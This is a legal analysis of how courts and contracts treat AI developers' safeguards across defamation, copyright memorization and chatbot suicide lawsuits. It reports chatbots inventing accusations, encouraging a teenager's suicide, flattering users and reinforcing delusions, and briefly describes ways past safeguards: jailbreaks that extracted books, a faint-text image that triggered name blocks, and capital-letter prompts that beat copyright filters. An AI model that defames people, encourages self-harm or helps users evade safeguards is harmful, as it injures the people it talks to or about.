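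The safe harbor would reward training directly, unlike Section 230 or the copyright safe harbor, but it has serious problems. Somebody would have to define standard practice and keep revising it, and a developer could follow an outdated list while knowing of a better method. Takedown works poorly when a chatbot generates a new answer each time. People would also misuse takedown requests, as some already have by forging court judgments to persuade internet companies to remove true information about them.

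The First Amendment is a further obstacle, because the Supreme Court derived the actual malice rule from it and a legislature can't simply replace the rule with a test of careful design. Henderson and colleagues reply that the rule makes less sense for software, which has no state of mind, but they also expect AI output to receive First Amendment protection. Their proposal is easier to defend when the false statement is about a private person, because the Constitution already allows private people to recover for negligence and the test of standard practices is close to a negligence test.

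### What the first cases counted as care

#### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, a radio host known for supporting gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. ChatGPT had also responded that it could not open the link the journalist gave it. He soon established that the claim was false and never published it.

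OpenAI won in May 2025, after both sides gathered evidence. The court held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because of ChatGPT's warnings. It also found no negligence. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters did not show what a more careful company would have done. He argued that OpenAI had marketed a research tool it knew could invent things. But Judge Adams (2026) later pointed out in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false.

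*Walters* somewhat eases the fear that safer training will count against a developer, because OpenAI's work on accuracy helped its defense. But the warnings mattered at least as much, and a warning costs almost nothing. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues had predicted that companies might invest in boilerplate warnings instead of accuracy. They doubted that warnings should usually be enough, since many users dismiss them, and OpenAI was advertising ChatGPT in app stores as a source of "Instant Answers".

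#### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained publicly to Google in December 2023 that its chatbot Bard had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Google later merged Bard into its newer product, Gemini. Starbuck's lawsuit concerns 22 statements that he says Google's AI generated between August and October 2025, including accusations of rape and a gun crime. He had written to the company on July 31 and August 12, before any of those statements. Google does not contend that they are true.

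A Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that Google had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* (2025). That explanation is inconsistent with the dates in the complaint.

On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had not asked her to apply Section 230, but argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or damages. She held that his letters could help prove actual malice if they identified the false statements, reached the people responsible for the product, and led to no correction. She declined to consider Google's disclaimers yet because there was no evidence of what users had seen. *Walters* did not help Google because the Georgia court had ruled with a full record of the facts, which Adams did not yet have.

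The ruling is weaker than the headlines suggested because Delaware requires a plaintiff to show only that success is possible, a lower bar than in federal court. Adams even accepted, for now, the chatbot's statements that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately biased it against people like him. Unless the chatbot could read Google's usage records, it probably made up that number, as it did the accusations.

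The court in *Starbuck* has not yet treated any control as evidence of care. Google's failure to act after a complaint may count against it, so the ruling mainly rewards fixing problems after they are reported. The ruling leaves open what a company has to do. Google objected that Starbuck had not explained how Google could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no authority requiring Starbuck to do so at this stage. A prompt attempt to stop the answers would probably help Google even if the attempt failed, because it is hard to call a company reckless about a statement it tried to suppress.

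A federal case in Illinois, brought against Google by James Keene, raises the same issue. Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing over AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reported that the court let a libel claim proceed in September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges that Google privately apologized after he complained in 2025 about an Overview that said he was serving a life sentence for three murders. In his amended complaint of October 14, he says that the life sentence reappeared in June 2026 and that later Overviews called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". If so, deleting the first summary would not have been enough to prevent the later ones.

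#### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling. Some said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. No such lawsuit existed. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. It attributes the cancellation of one $150,000 contract to the false statements and puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

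Volokh considers this case considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and can point to lost business. It could therefore win by proving negligence. But the case has been slow to reach that question. Google moved it to federal court, and on January 9, 2026, a judge sent it back because Google had missed the deadline for moving it (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business*, 2026). The ruling did not address whether Google was negligent.

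A trial would be a good test of the retrieval design. Wolf River alleges that the Overview cited numerous sources, none of which contained the accusation. An output filter that compared each generated sentence with its cited pages might have caught the error before any customer saw it. Researchers had proposed such comparisons by 2023. A jury could reasonably ask why Google did not use such a filter or, if it did, whether the filter was good enough.

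A German court has already held Google responsible for similar errors. Two publishers in Munich sued because AI Overviews had falsely connected them to scams, and Google had not corrected the summaries after a cease-and-desist letter, according to ASIS International (2026). The court rejected Google's argument that the content was not its own. Google is contesting the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

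### Blocking a name

Name blocks, the quickest after-the-fact fix, came to public attention in late November 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message instead of writing "David Mayer". OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it removed the block. But users found several other names that had the same effect.

One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 after ChatGPT generated a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. He had actually reported the bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had generated a false sexual harassment accusation against him and cited a newspaper article that did not exist. OpenAI did not explain each block, but complaints are the most likely reason for these two.

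A name block is simple because it doesn't have to interpret the answer. An engineer can add a name to the blocklist in minutes, the check takes almost no computation per request, and the company can easily prove to a court when the block began. Correcting the model itself would take far more training and testing.

The block also suppressed far more than the false statement. ChatGPT could not describe Hood's actual role in exposing the bribery, or discuss anyone else named Brian Hood. A teacher with a student of that name could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. Strangers could also exploit the blocks, as the prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed by ending a conversation with an image that contained a blocked name in faint lettering.

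The blocks did not change the model's weights. They did not apply to developers who used OpenAI's models through its API, and a user could try describing a person without naming him. A block can still protect someone's reputation quite well, because most people who want to know about him will type his name, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

European privacy law requires companies to do more than block a chatbot's answers about a person. Under the GDPR, they must keep personal data accurate, and people have a right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, filed a complaint in Austria because ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could block it only by blocking all answers about the person.

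In March 2025, noyb filed a second complaint, in Norway, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The invented story included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web for better information and no longer repeated the accusation, but noyb argued that the false data might remain inside the model.

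Regulators disagree about whether language models contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a model's weights do not store it. Later that year, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, said that it depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, OpenAI may have to correct only what ChatGPT tells its users, and retrieval or a targeted output filter could be enough. If a regulator finds that the false story is in the weights, OpenAI may have to change the model itself.

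## Copyrighted text and images in AI outputs: court rulings and contracts that require filters

Courts in copyright cases face the same question that divides the privacy regulators, namely whether a model's weights contain its training material. A filter can protect the developer if the only unlawful copy is the one a user would see, but if the weights are also a copy, the developer may have infringed before anyone types a prompt.

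### How a model memorizes text

A model has memorized a passage when it can reproduce the passage, or something very close to it, from its weights. If a user supplies the first line of a song and the model gives each correct next word a probability of 99%, it will produce the next 100 words exactly about 37% of the time. At 90% per word, this falls to about 0.003%. So a model reproduces only text it has learned almost perfectly, which is mostly text that appears many times in the training data, such as hit songs and bestselling novels.

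Researchers had already extracted long parts of copyrighted books from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) then extracted long passages from four commercial models whose developers had added safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not need a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get around the safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed one, but then reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. Few readers would go to such trouble for a book, so the experiment is better evidence of what the weights contain than of lost sales.

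### Why section 512 doesn't fit

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) conclude in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that the four safe harbors in section 512 offer model developers very little protection. An internet provider qualifies by passing on material unchanged at a user's direction, whereas a developer picks the training data and the model transforms it. The safe harbor for caches covers temporary copies made after a user's request, but a developer copies the works before it has any users. A host must be storing material its users chose to upload, which doesn't describe training data the developer picked. A search engine must be pointing to material elsewhere, but a model contains the material. Parts of a product might still qualify, such as a chatbot's links to web pages or a dataset that a customer uploads for fine-tuning.

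A developer therefore can't earn this protection for its model by handling takedown requests. Lee and colleagues still expected complaints to matter. Under the case law of 2024, if Disney had complained about a generated picture of Elsa from *Frozen*, the service would have had to prevent similar pictures. It would then have had to decide which pictures count as similar. Blocking only the exact picture or prompt achieves almost nothing, but blocking the character might mean steering the model away from blond cartoon figures in blue dresses, which would also block Alice in Wonderland and Cinderella.

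After *Cox v. Sony*, a general-purpose service is no longer liable for its users' infringements just because it knows about them. Developers still face claims that they themselves copied a work, whether in the training data, the weights or an answer.

### Filters in the American cases

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the maker of the chatbot Claude for training on their books. Anthropic relied on fair use, which depends partly on whether the copying served a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, even assuming the model had memorized the books. The authors had not alleged that Claude ever gave a user an infringing passage. Alsup noted that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to block such passages, and compared it to Google's limits on how much of a scanned book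 a reader can see. He added that the case would have been different if users had received infringing outputs.

The filter helped Anthropic even though no statute required one. How much it helped is unclear because the authors suing Anthropic did not contest the outputs, so nobody tested the filter in court. Ahmed and colleagues' success with Claude suggests that a determined user could have bypassed it.

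Two days later another federal judge in California ruled for Meta in a similar case over Llama, mainly because the authors had presented little evidence of harm to their market. Meta had trained its models further to keep them from repeating protected text, and experts could extract no more than 50 words of any plaintiff's book. Putting the control in the model's training was sensible, since anyone can download Llama and run it without a filter.

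Anthropic's large payment was over pirated books, not its models' outputs. Alsup also held that Anthropic had no fair use defense for downloading pirated books to build a permanent library. The company then agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books, PPC Land reported. It had to destroy the pirated files but did not have to retrain its models. American copyright law sets statutory damages per work, regardless of how often the defendant uses it, so a developer that buys its books but lets one song through its filter a thousand times owes one award. A developer that pirates a million books could owe a million awards, even if it filters its outputs perfectly. The greatest financial pressure is therefore on how a company acquires its data.

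#### The agreement in *Concord*

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers sued in 2023 over both training and outputs, alleging that Claude reproduced their lyrics. They also asked for a court order against Anthropic while the case continued. The two sides settled that part of the dispute with an agreement, which the judge approved in January 2025. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models. It may redesign them as long as they do not become materially less effective. If the publishers find that Claude still outputs their lyrics, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate promptly and tell them how and when it will fix the problem, or that it won't.

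Lee and colleagues had described a stricter version of this arrangement, in which a court forbids infringing outputs and lets the developer choose the filter. Under that order, any lyric that got past the filter could put the company in contempt of court. The stipulation instead requires Anthropic to maintain its safeguards and answer complaints, which is more realistic for a system that will sometimes fail. It does not restrict training, and in March 2025 the judge refused to bar Anthropic from training on the lyrics while the case was pending.

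Guardrails can also be used as evidence against a company. The music publishers suing Anthropic argued that it would not have built them unless it knew users were asking for lyrics, and in October 2025 the judge let their claims over users' infringements go forward. After *Cox*, such knowledge helps a plaintiff much less, so installing a filter is now less legally risky for a developer.

### Munich: the copy inside the model

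GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On November 11, 2025, a regional court in Munich ruled that OpenAI had copied the lyrics both by memorizing them in the model and by showing them to users (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). European law lets companies copy works to analyze them for patterns, unless the owner has opted out. The court held that this exception covers preparing the training data but not the training itself.

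OpenAI objected that GEMA had not identified any specific data in the model that corresponded to a song. According to Conventus Law, the court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also discards part of the original and stores the rest in another form but is still a copy of the recording. The court found it sufficient that prompts as simple as a request for a song's chorus produced recognizable lyrics. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs because users who wrote such simple prompts had contributed so little to them.

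A filter can't cure the first of these infringements, because the copy would have remained in the model's weights even if OpenAI had blocked every lyric. But GEMA proved that the copy existed by getting the model to recite it, and a good filter would have made that much harder. In practice, a filter may therefore protect a developer fairly well even where it doesn't reduce legal liability. The court ordered OpenAI to stop storing the lyrics on infrastructure in Germany, according to HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, so moving the servers abroad might deal with the storage, though not with lyrics shown to German users. OpenAI has appealed to the Higher Regional Court.

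The same Munich court went further on July 31, 2026, in a case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. The case covered six works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin". GEMA's staff entered the original lyrics with a title and a musical style, but no melody. Some outputs resembled the originals after a few attempts, but "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176 identical prompts. The court ordered Suno to stop storing the works in its model's parameters and to stop offering the model in Germany, with fines of up to €250,000 for each future violation, PPC Land reports. The court also denied Suno the hosting exemption in the Digital Services Act because it considered the generated songs Suno's own content.

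Because Suno had trained its model in the United States, the judges also applied American fair use law and decided that it did not excuse the training. They said the rulings for Anthropic and Meta were different because nobody had shown infringing outputs in those cases. If American judges agree, a developer's fair use defense for training will depend partly on how well it controls outputs, which gives the developer a strong reason to filter them.

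The court's reasoning on market harm is less convincing. It said that because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024, even one similar song per 176 prompts would have a significant effect. But that rate came from people who pasted in a song's real lyrics, which most visitors presumably don't do. The low rate did help Suno against one of GEMA's claims, which the court rejected because a user who may need 176 attempts can't obtain the song whenever they choose.

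The Suno judgment can also be appealed. In November 2025, England's High Court reached the opposite conclusion about weights, finding that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store copies of the photographs in its training data. During that trial, Getty Images dropped its claim about the generator's outputs, partly because the developer, Stability AI, had already blocked the prompts in question. Both courts may be right about the facts, since a model can memorize a famous chorus without retaining a copy of an ordinary stock photograph.

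### Can a developer take a work out of a model?

The Munich orders are difficult for engineers to carry out. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three operations that people often confuse. A developer can delete a song from its training files, which doesn't change the existing weights. It can remove the song's influence on the weights, but the only sure way is to train a new model without the song. Or it can suppress the song in the outputs with extra training, a system prompt or a filter. Most "unlearning" methods for chatbots and image generators only suppress outputs. There are faster ways to remove a work's influence than training a new model, but researchers developed nearly all of them for models that sort things into categories, and the most reliable ones work only if the developer planned for them before training.

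Removing copyrighted images of a character from the training data does not guarantee that a model can't generate that character. The developers of the image generator CommonCanvas trained it without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it can still draw him because the training data included people's own photographs with Mickey in them. To be sure of excluding Spider-Man, a developer might have to discard photographs of Halloween costumes and perhaps all comic books, which would make the model worse at many other things.

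Filters suppress content without removing it. A system that never shows users Spider-Man still holds information about what he looks like, because its filter needs that information to detect him. Filters also have no exact rule to apply, because copyright protects against "substantially similar" copies, a test that depends on a judge's or jury's impression. A technique that blocks one drawing of Mickey Mouse may miss another.

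Lyrics are easier to keep out of a model than characters because they are exact text. A model trained without any copy of a song is unlikely to recite it, but the developer has to find and remove every fan page that quotes it. Doing this again for each complaint is too expensive, but it is more affordable when the company is about to train a new model anyway. The ruling against OpenAI concerned only models 4 and 4o, and Mondaq noted at the time that the current model was already 5.1. An order against an old model has little effect on its developer unless the next model has memorized the same songs.

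### Filtering, deduplication and licensing

Developers can reduce memorization by removing repeated text from the data before training. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorized text about ten times less often. Deduplication takes little compute compared with training, but it does not eliminate memorization. It is least effective for the most famous texts, because they appear on thousands of pages with different layouts, typing errors and commentary.

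A filter that compares each answer with an index of protected works is better at catching copies of those works, because their owners can supply them for the index. But it is weak at catching anything short of an exact match. Daphne Ippolito and colleagues showed in 2023 that blocking every verbatim match with the training data still lets near copies through, and that users can get around such a filter, for example by writing the prompt in capital letters. Some infringing outputs may repeat almost none of the original's wording. In October 2025, a federal judge in New York held that a jury could find ChatGPT's detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel.

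Of the three, only a license can make the copy in the weights lawful. Licensing can also weaken other developers' fair use defenses. Lee and colleagues explain that once a market for licenses is established, unlicensed copying deprives the owner of a sale, which counts against fair use. But if the copying is fair use, no one needs a license and the market may never develop. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases refused to count lost fees for training licenses as harm, so American developers can still argue that they don't need a license. That argument is harder for German developers to make. GEMA has offered AI companies a license since 2024, for 30% of their net income from the service.

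Developers that license training data may still need output controls, because a copyright owner can permit training and still object to outputs that copy its work. Udio, a competitor of Suno, stopped letting users download the songs they had generated when it settled with Universal Music in October 2025.

### The European code of practice

The European Union published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires them to have a copyright policy. The code's copyright chapter commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training material. They must also accept complaints from copyright owners and prohibit infringing uses in their terms, or warn against such uses in the documentation if the model is open source.

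The code lets the developer choose between training and filtering. However, the commitment also covers models the developer supplies to other companies, so a filter that runs only in the developer's own chatbot may not satisfy it.

Signing the code does not protect a company from copyright lawsuits. The Munich court said so in the Suno case, citing the European Commission's guide, according to PPC Land. A developer could keep every promise in the code and still lose a lawsuit to GEMA over what its model's weights contain. The code makes it easier to deal with the regulator, which gives a company some reason to adopt safeguards, but much less than immunity from those lawsuits would.

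### Private safe harbors: Microsoft's promise to pay

The clearest reward for running a copyright filter comes from a contract. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any judgment or settlement. The promise applied "as long as the customer used the guardrails and content filters" in the product, as quoted in Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces New Generative AI Copyright Commitment* (2023). Microsoft later extended the promise, now called the Customer Copyright Commitment, to companies that use its Azure cloud service to build their own products on OpenAI's models.

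Those companies have to do more, because they can change the settings. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the conditions:

- The product must include a system prompt that directs the model to avoid copyright infringement.
- The customer must test the product for copied material, deal with any significant copying that continues, and keep a report to show Microsoft if there is a claim.
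- For text, the filters for protected material and for jailbreaks must be "configured on in filter mode".
- For code, the customer may let the first of these filters label a match instead of blocking it, but must then comply with the license of the matching code.

Some customers run the filter in parallel with the answer so that users see text sooner. The promise then does not cover text that the filter flags afterward. Image generation has no requirements beyond the system prompt and the testing, perhaps because similarity is much harder for software to judge in pictures than in text.

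These conditions bind only the customer, and only if it wants the protection. A company that uses a ready-made Copilot can't alter the filters and has nothing to configure. The copyright owner is not a party to the contract, so the contract doesn't limit whom the owner can sue. It only determines who pays, whereas a statutory safe harbor removes the owner's claim. The financial effect on the customer is nearly the same either way, provided the customer can prove it met the conditions.

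Customers may find it difficult to meet Microsoft's conditions for protection against copyright claims. David Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, which advises Microsoft's customers, expected few of them to do so (Berry, 2025). The terms also change. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) reports that customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building assistants, lose the protection for that model's output unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards. Microsoft does give more notice than a court, allowing customers six months to adopt most new requirements.

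The testing report requirement reverses the usual incentive not to look for problems. The customer loses its coverage if it has not tested, and finding copied material does not affect that coverage if the customer fixes the problem.

OpenAI also indemnifies business customers, but not those who disabled or ignored its filters and citation features. Adobe's indemnity for its Firefly image generator relies more on the training stage, because Adobe trained the model mainly on stock images it had licensed and on works whose copyright had expired. Lee and colleagues think fear of legal fees partly explains such offers. A large AI company can absorb the cost of a lawsuit that might force a small customer to settle.

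A customer who rents access to a model can't retrain it, so Microsoft's conditions cover the prompts, filters and tests that a customer can control. If a customer meets every condition and the model still copies a song, Microsoft pays. This gives Microsoft a reason to want models that memorize less, and it can press the developers who supply its models to reduce memorization.

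## Suicide and self-harm lawsuits against chatbot makers: liability for product design

If a chatbot encourages a teenager's suicide, the parents can sue the developer for negligence or for a defective product, and a jury may have to judge the chatbot's design. No safe harbor clearly covers these claims, so the legal pressure on developers comes mainly from ordinary negligence and product liability law. Courts are still working out how that law applies to chatbots.

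### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional and real people. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a few months, mostly to a character from *Game of Thrones*, and withdrew from his family. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024, he died by suicide moments after he told the character that he could come home to it right away and it encouraged him to.

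Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Google had supplied computing power and later licensed the model in a $2.7 billion deal. Her claims included defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed her allegations were true and let nearly all the claims proceed.

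Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product for only part of Garcia's complaint. Garcia objected to what the characters had written about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not check ages, had no way to report a problem, gave its characters human mannerisms such as stuttering, and did not let users exclude indecent material. Conway held that product liability law applies to design choices like these, but not to "ideas or expressions within the app".

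Age checks, reporting tools and content settings are outside the model. Only the mannerisms depend much on training, and a company can partly produce those with a system prompt. The ruling therefore gives a developer more reason to add software around the model than to retrain it. A plaintiff who objects to how training shaped the answers comes close to objecting to the ideas in them. The distinction between design and ideas may not last, because almost every flaw in a language model appears in the text it produces.

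On negligence, Conway held that the company owed a duty because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control that risk. She found no authority, however, for treating the company like a hospital, which has custody of its patients. The failure-to-warn claim survived because Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about the danger. Conway dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct was not directed at Garcia herself.

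Google's part in the case is another example of research becoming evidence. Its employees had studied the dangers of an earlier chatbot that Character.AI's founders built there, and Google had refused to release it. Conway held that this research could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider any corrective measures Google took afterward.

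In July 2025 Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026). The defendants settled in January 2026. *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm* (Brown, 2026) reports that they also settled similar suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

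### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the conversations continued. They also argued that OpenAI already had the technology to stop a dangerous conversation, because the company used that technology to block requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

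If the allegation is right, a classifier worked but nobody had connected it to anything that would protect the user. That is much easier to show a jury than a flaw in training. The Raines also challenged the training, amending their complaint in October 2025 to allege that OpenAI had weakened its guidelines for the model. According to the amended complaint, OpenAI had once instructed the model to refuse such conversations and later instructed it to continue them.

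Seven more suits followed on November 6, 2025. One concerned Zane Shamblin, 23, whose family blames his mental illness and suicide on ChatGPT's upgrade to the GPT-4o model, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). The San Francisco County Superior Court brought the California cases together in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The proceeding initially covered twelve cases, and some plaintiffs alleged that the chatbot had reinforced delusions, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

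The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that the number of lawsuits had grown to 33 by December 1, 2026, all before Judge Ethan Schulman. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, in which case strict product liability would not apply. That question was still open.

Later complaints go beyond product law. Those filed in October 2026 also allege invasion of privacy, manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide (Gibson, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). A federal court may rule on some of the issues first. In April 2026 a judge refused to pause a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

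Courts have occasionally ordered a control before deciding who is liable. The same month, a San Francisco judge required OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended while his ex-girlfriend's case continued, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Suspending an account is post-hoc remediation, and it protects people only from users someone has already reported.

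States have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026, followed by eight more on October 14. Their main claim is that OpenAI advertised its products as safe when they were not, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also allege that OpenAI tested new models too little and that some guardrails are easy to get around. As with New Mexico's case against Meta, a company can reduce its liability for misleading safety claims by promising less, but the allegations about testing give it a reason to test more before release.

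### The companies' replies

#### Free speech

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, courts had long dismissed suits that blamed media companies for harmful speech, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive the characters' messages.

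Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when a language model determines what to remove from a website. FIRE calls Conway's analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025), Volokh, the law professor who studies AI libel, compared the chatbots to *Romeo and Juliet*, which portrays teenage suicide romantically. He did not think a jury should decide whether such a portrayal is reasonable.

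The comparison is weaker for a private conversation than for a published play, because a chatbot can respond to a particular child who has just described a plan, while Shakespeare did not know who was in the audience. Mary Anne Franks, another law professor, told Bloomberg Government that output can be speech and still lack protection, since some states make it a crime to tell someone to commit suicide. A free-speech defense also does little to protect a company that failed to check ages or act on its own alerts.

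#### Section 230

Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had invoked Section 230 in the chatbot injury cases by October 2025. (Brown writes that Conway rejected the companies' immunity under Section 230, which appears to be a mistake.) Relatives of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University expect OpenAI to raise it in their suit, and argue that OpenAI creates ChatGPT's answers itself. Section 230 is hard to combine with a free speech defense, because a company that describes the output as its own expression can hardly attribute it to someone else. A company can avoid some of that difficulty by relying on users' right to receive information.

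#### Misuse and causation

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit by arguing that their son's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company said that he had considered suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without parental consent and evading its safeguards.

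The point about his history is serious, because the parents must prove that the chatbot contributed to the death. Misuse is a less promising defense, since product law generally expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week.

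OpenAI has a stronger defense when a user attacks someone else. It says it could not have known what the Florida State shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### What the companies changed

Many of the changes since 2024 limit who can use a product or let parents supervise its use, and don't involve training, filters or repairs. Character.AI relied more and more on such limits.

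| Date | Change at Character.AI | Place of control |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Pop-up with a crisis line when a user mentions self-harm | Output filter with a crisis referral |
| December 2024 | Separate, more cautious model for users under 18 | Training-time control |
| December 2024 | More classifiers on users' messages and the characters' answers | Output filter |
| March 2025 | Weekly summary of a teenager's activity for parents | Parental control |
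| November 2025 | Age checks, and no more open-ended chat for users under 18 | Limit on minors |

OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and changed the model more often.

| Date | Change at OpenAI | Place of control |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much | Post-hoc remediation |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default | Model replacement |
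| September 2025 | Sensitive conversations go to a slower model that reasons before it answers | Routing, outside the model |
| September 2025 | Parents can set limits and receive alerts about possible self-harm | Parental control |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 retrained for conversations with distressed users | Training-time control |
| January 2026 | Software estimates users' ages and restricts likely minors | Age prediction |
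| February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT altogether | Withdrawal |
| May 2026 | An adult can name a trusted contact, whom OpenAI may alert | Crisis referral |

#### How much did retraining help?

OpenAI prepared its October 2025 update with more than 170 clinicians and published figures on it. In one test, clinicians judged over 1,800 answers to difficult conversations and compared the new model with GPT-4o. In another, software measured how often the new model and the previous GPT-5 gave the kind of answer OpenAI wanted. OpenAI also estimated the change in ordinary use.

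| Subject | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Desired answers in the automated test, before and after | Estimated fall in undesired answers in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% | 77% to 91% | 65% |
| Psychosis and mania | 39% | 27% to 92% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | 50% to 97% | 80% |

These are large improvements for a few months of work, but OpenAI defined the desired answers and chose the conversations. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The improvement also looks smaller in their ratings than in the automated scores, although the two tests used different models for comparison. Software may overstate the gain when it scores answers against the same guidelines the developer used in training. Better answers in a test also don't establish that fewer people harmed themselves.

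The case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, concerns the newer version of ChatGPT. He died in April 2026, after OpenAI had retrained GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and agreed to help him schedule posts to appear after he died. If the allegations are true, ChatGPT still had serious failures after the retraining.

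#### What the timing can show

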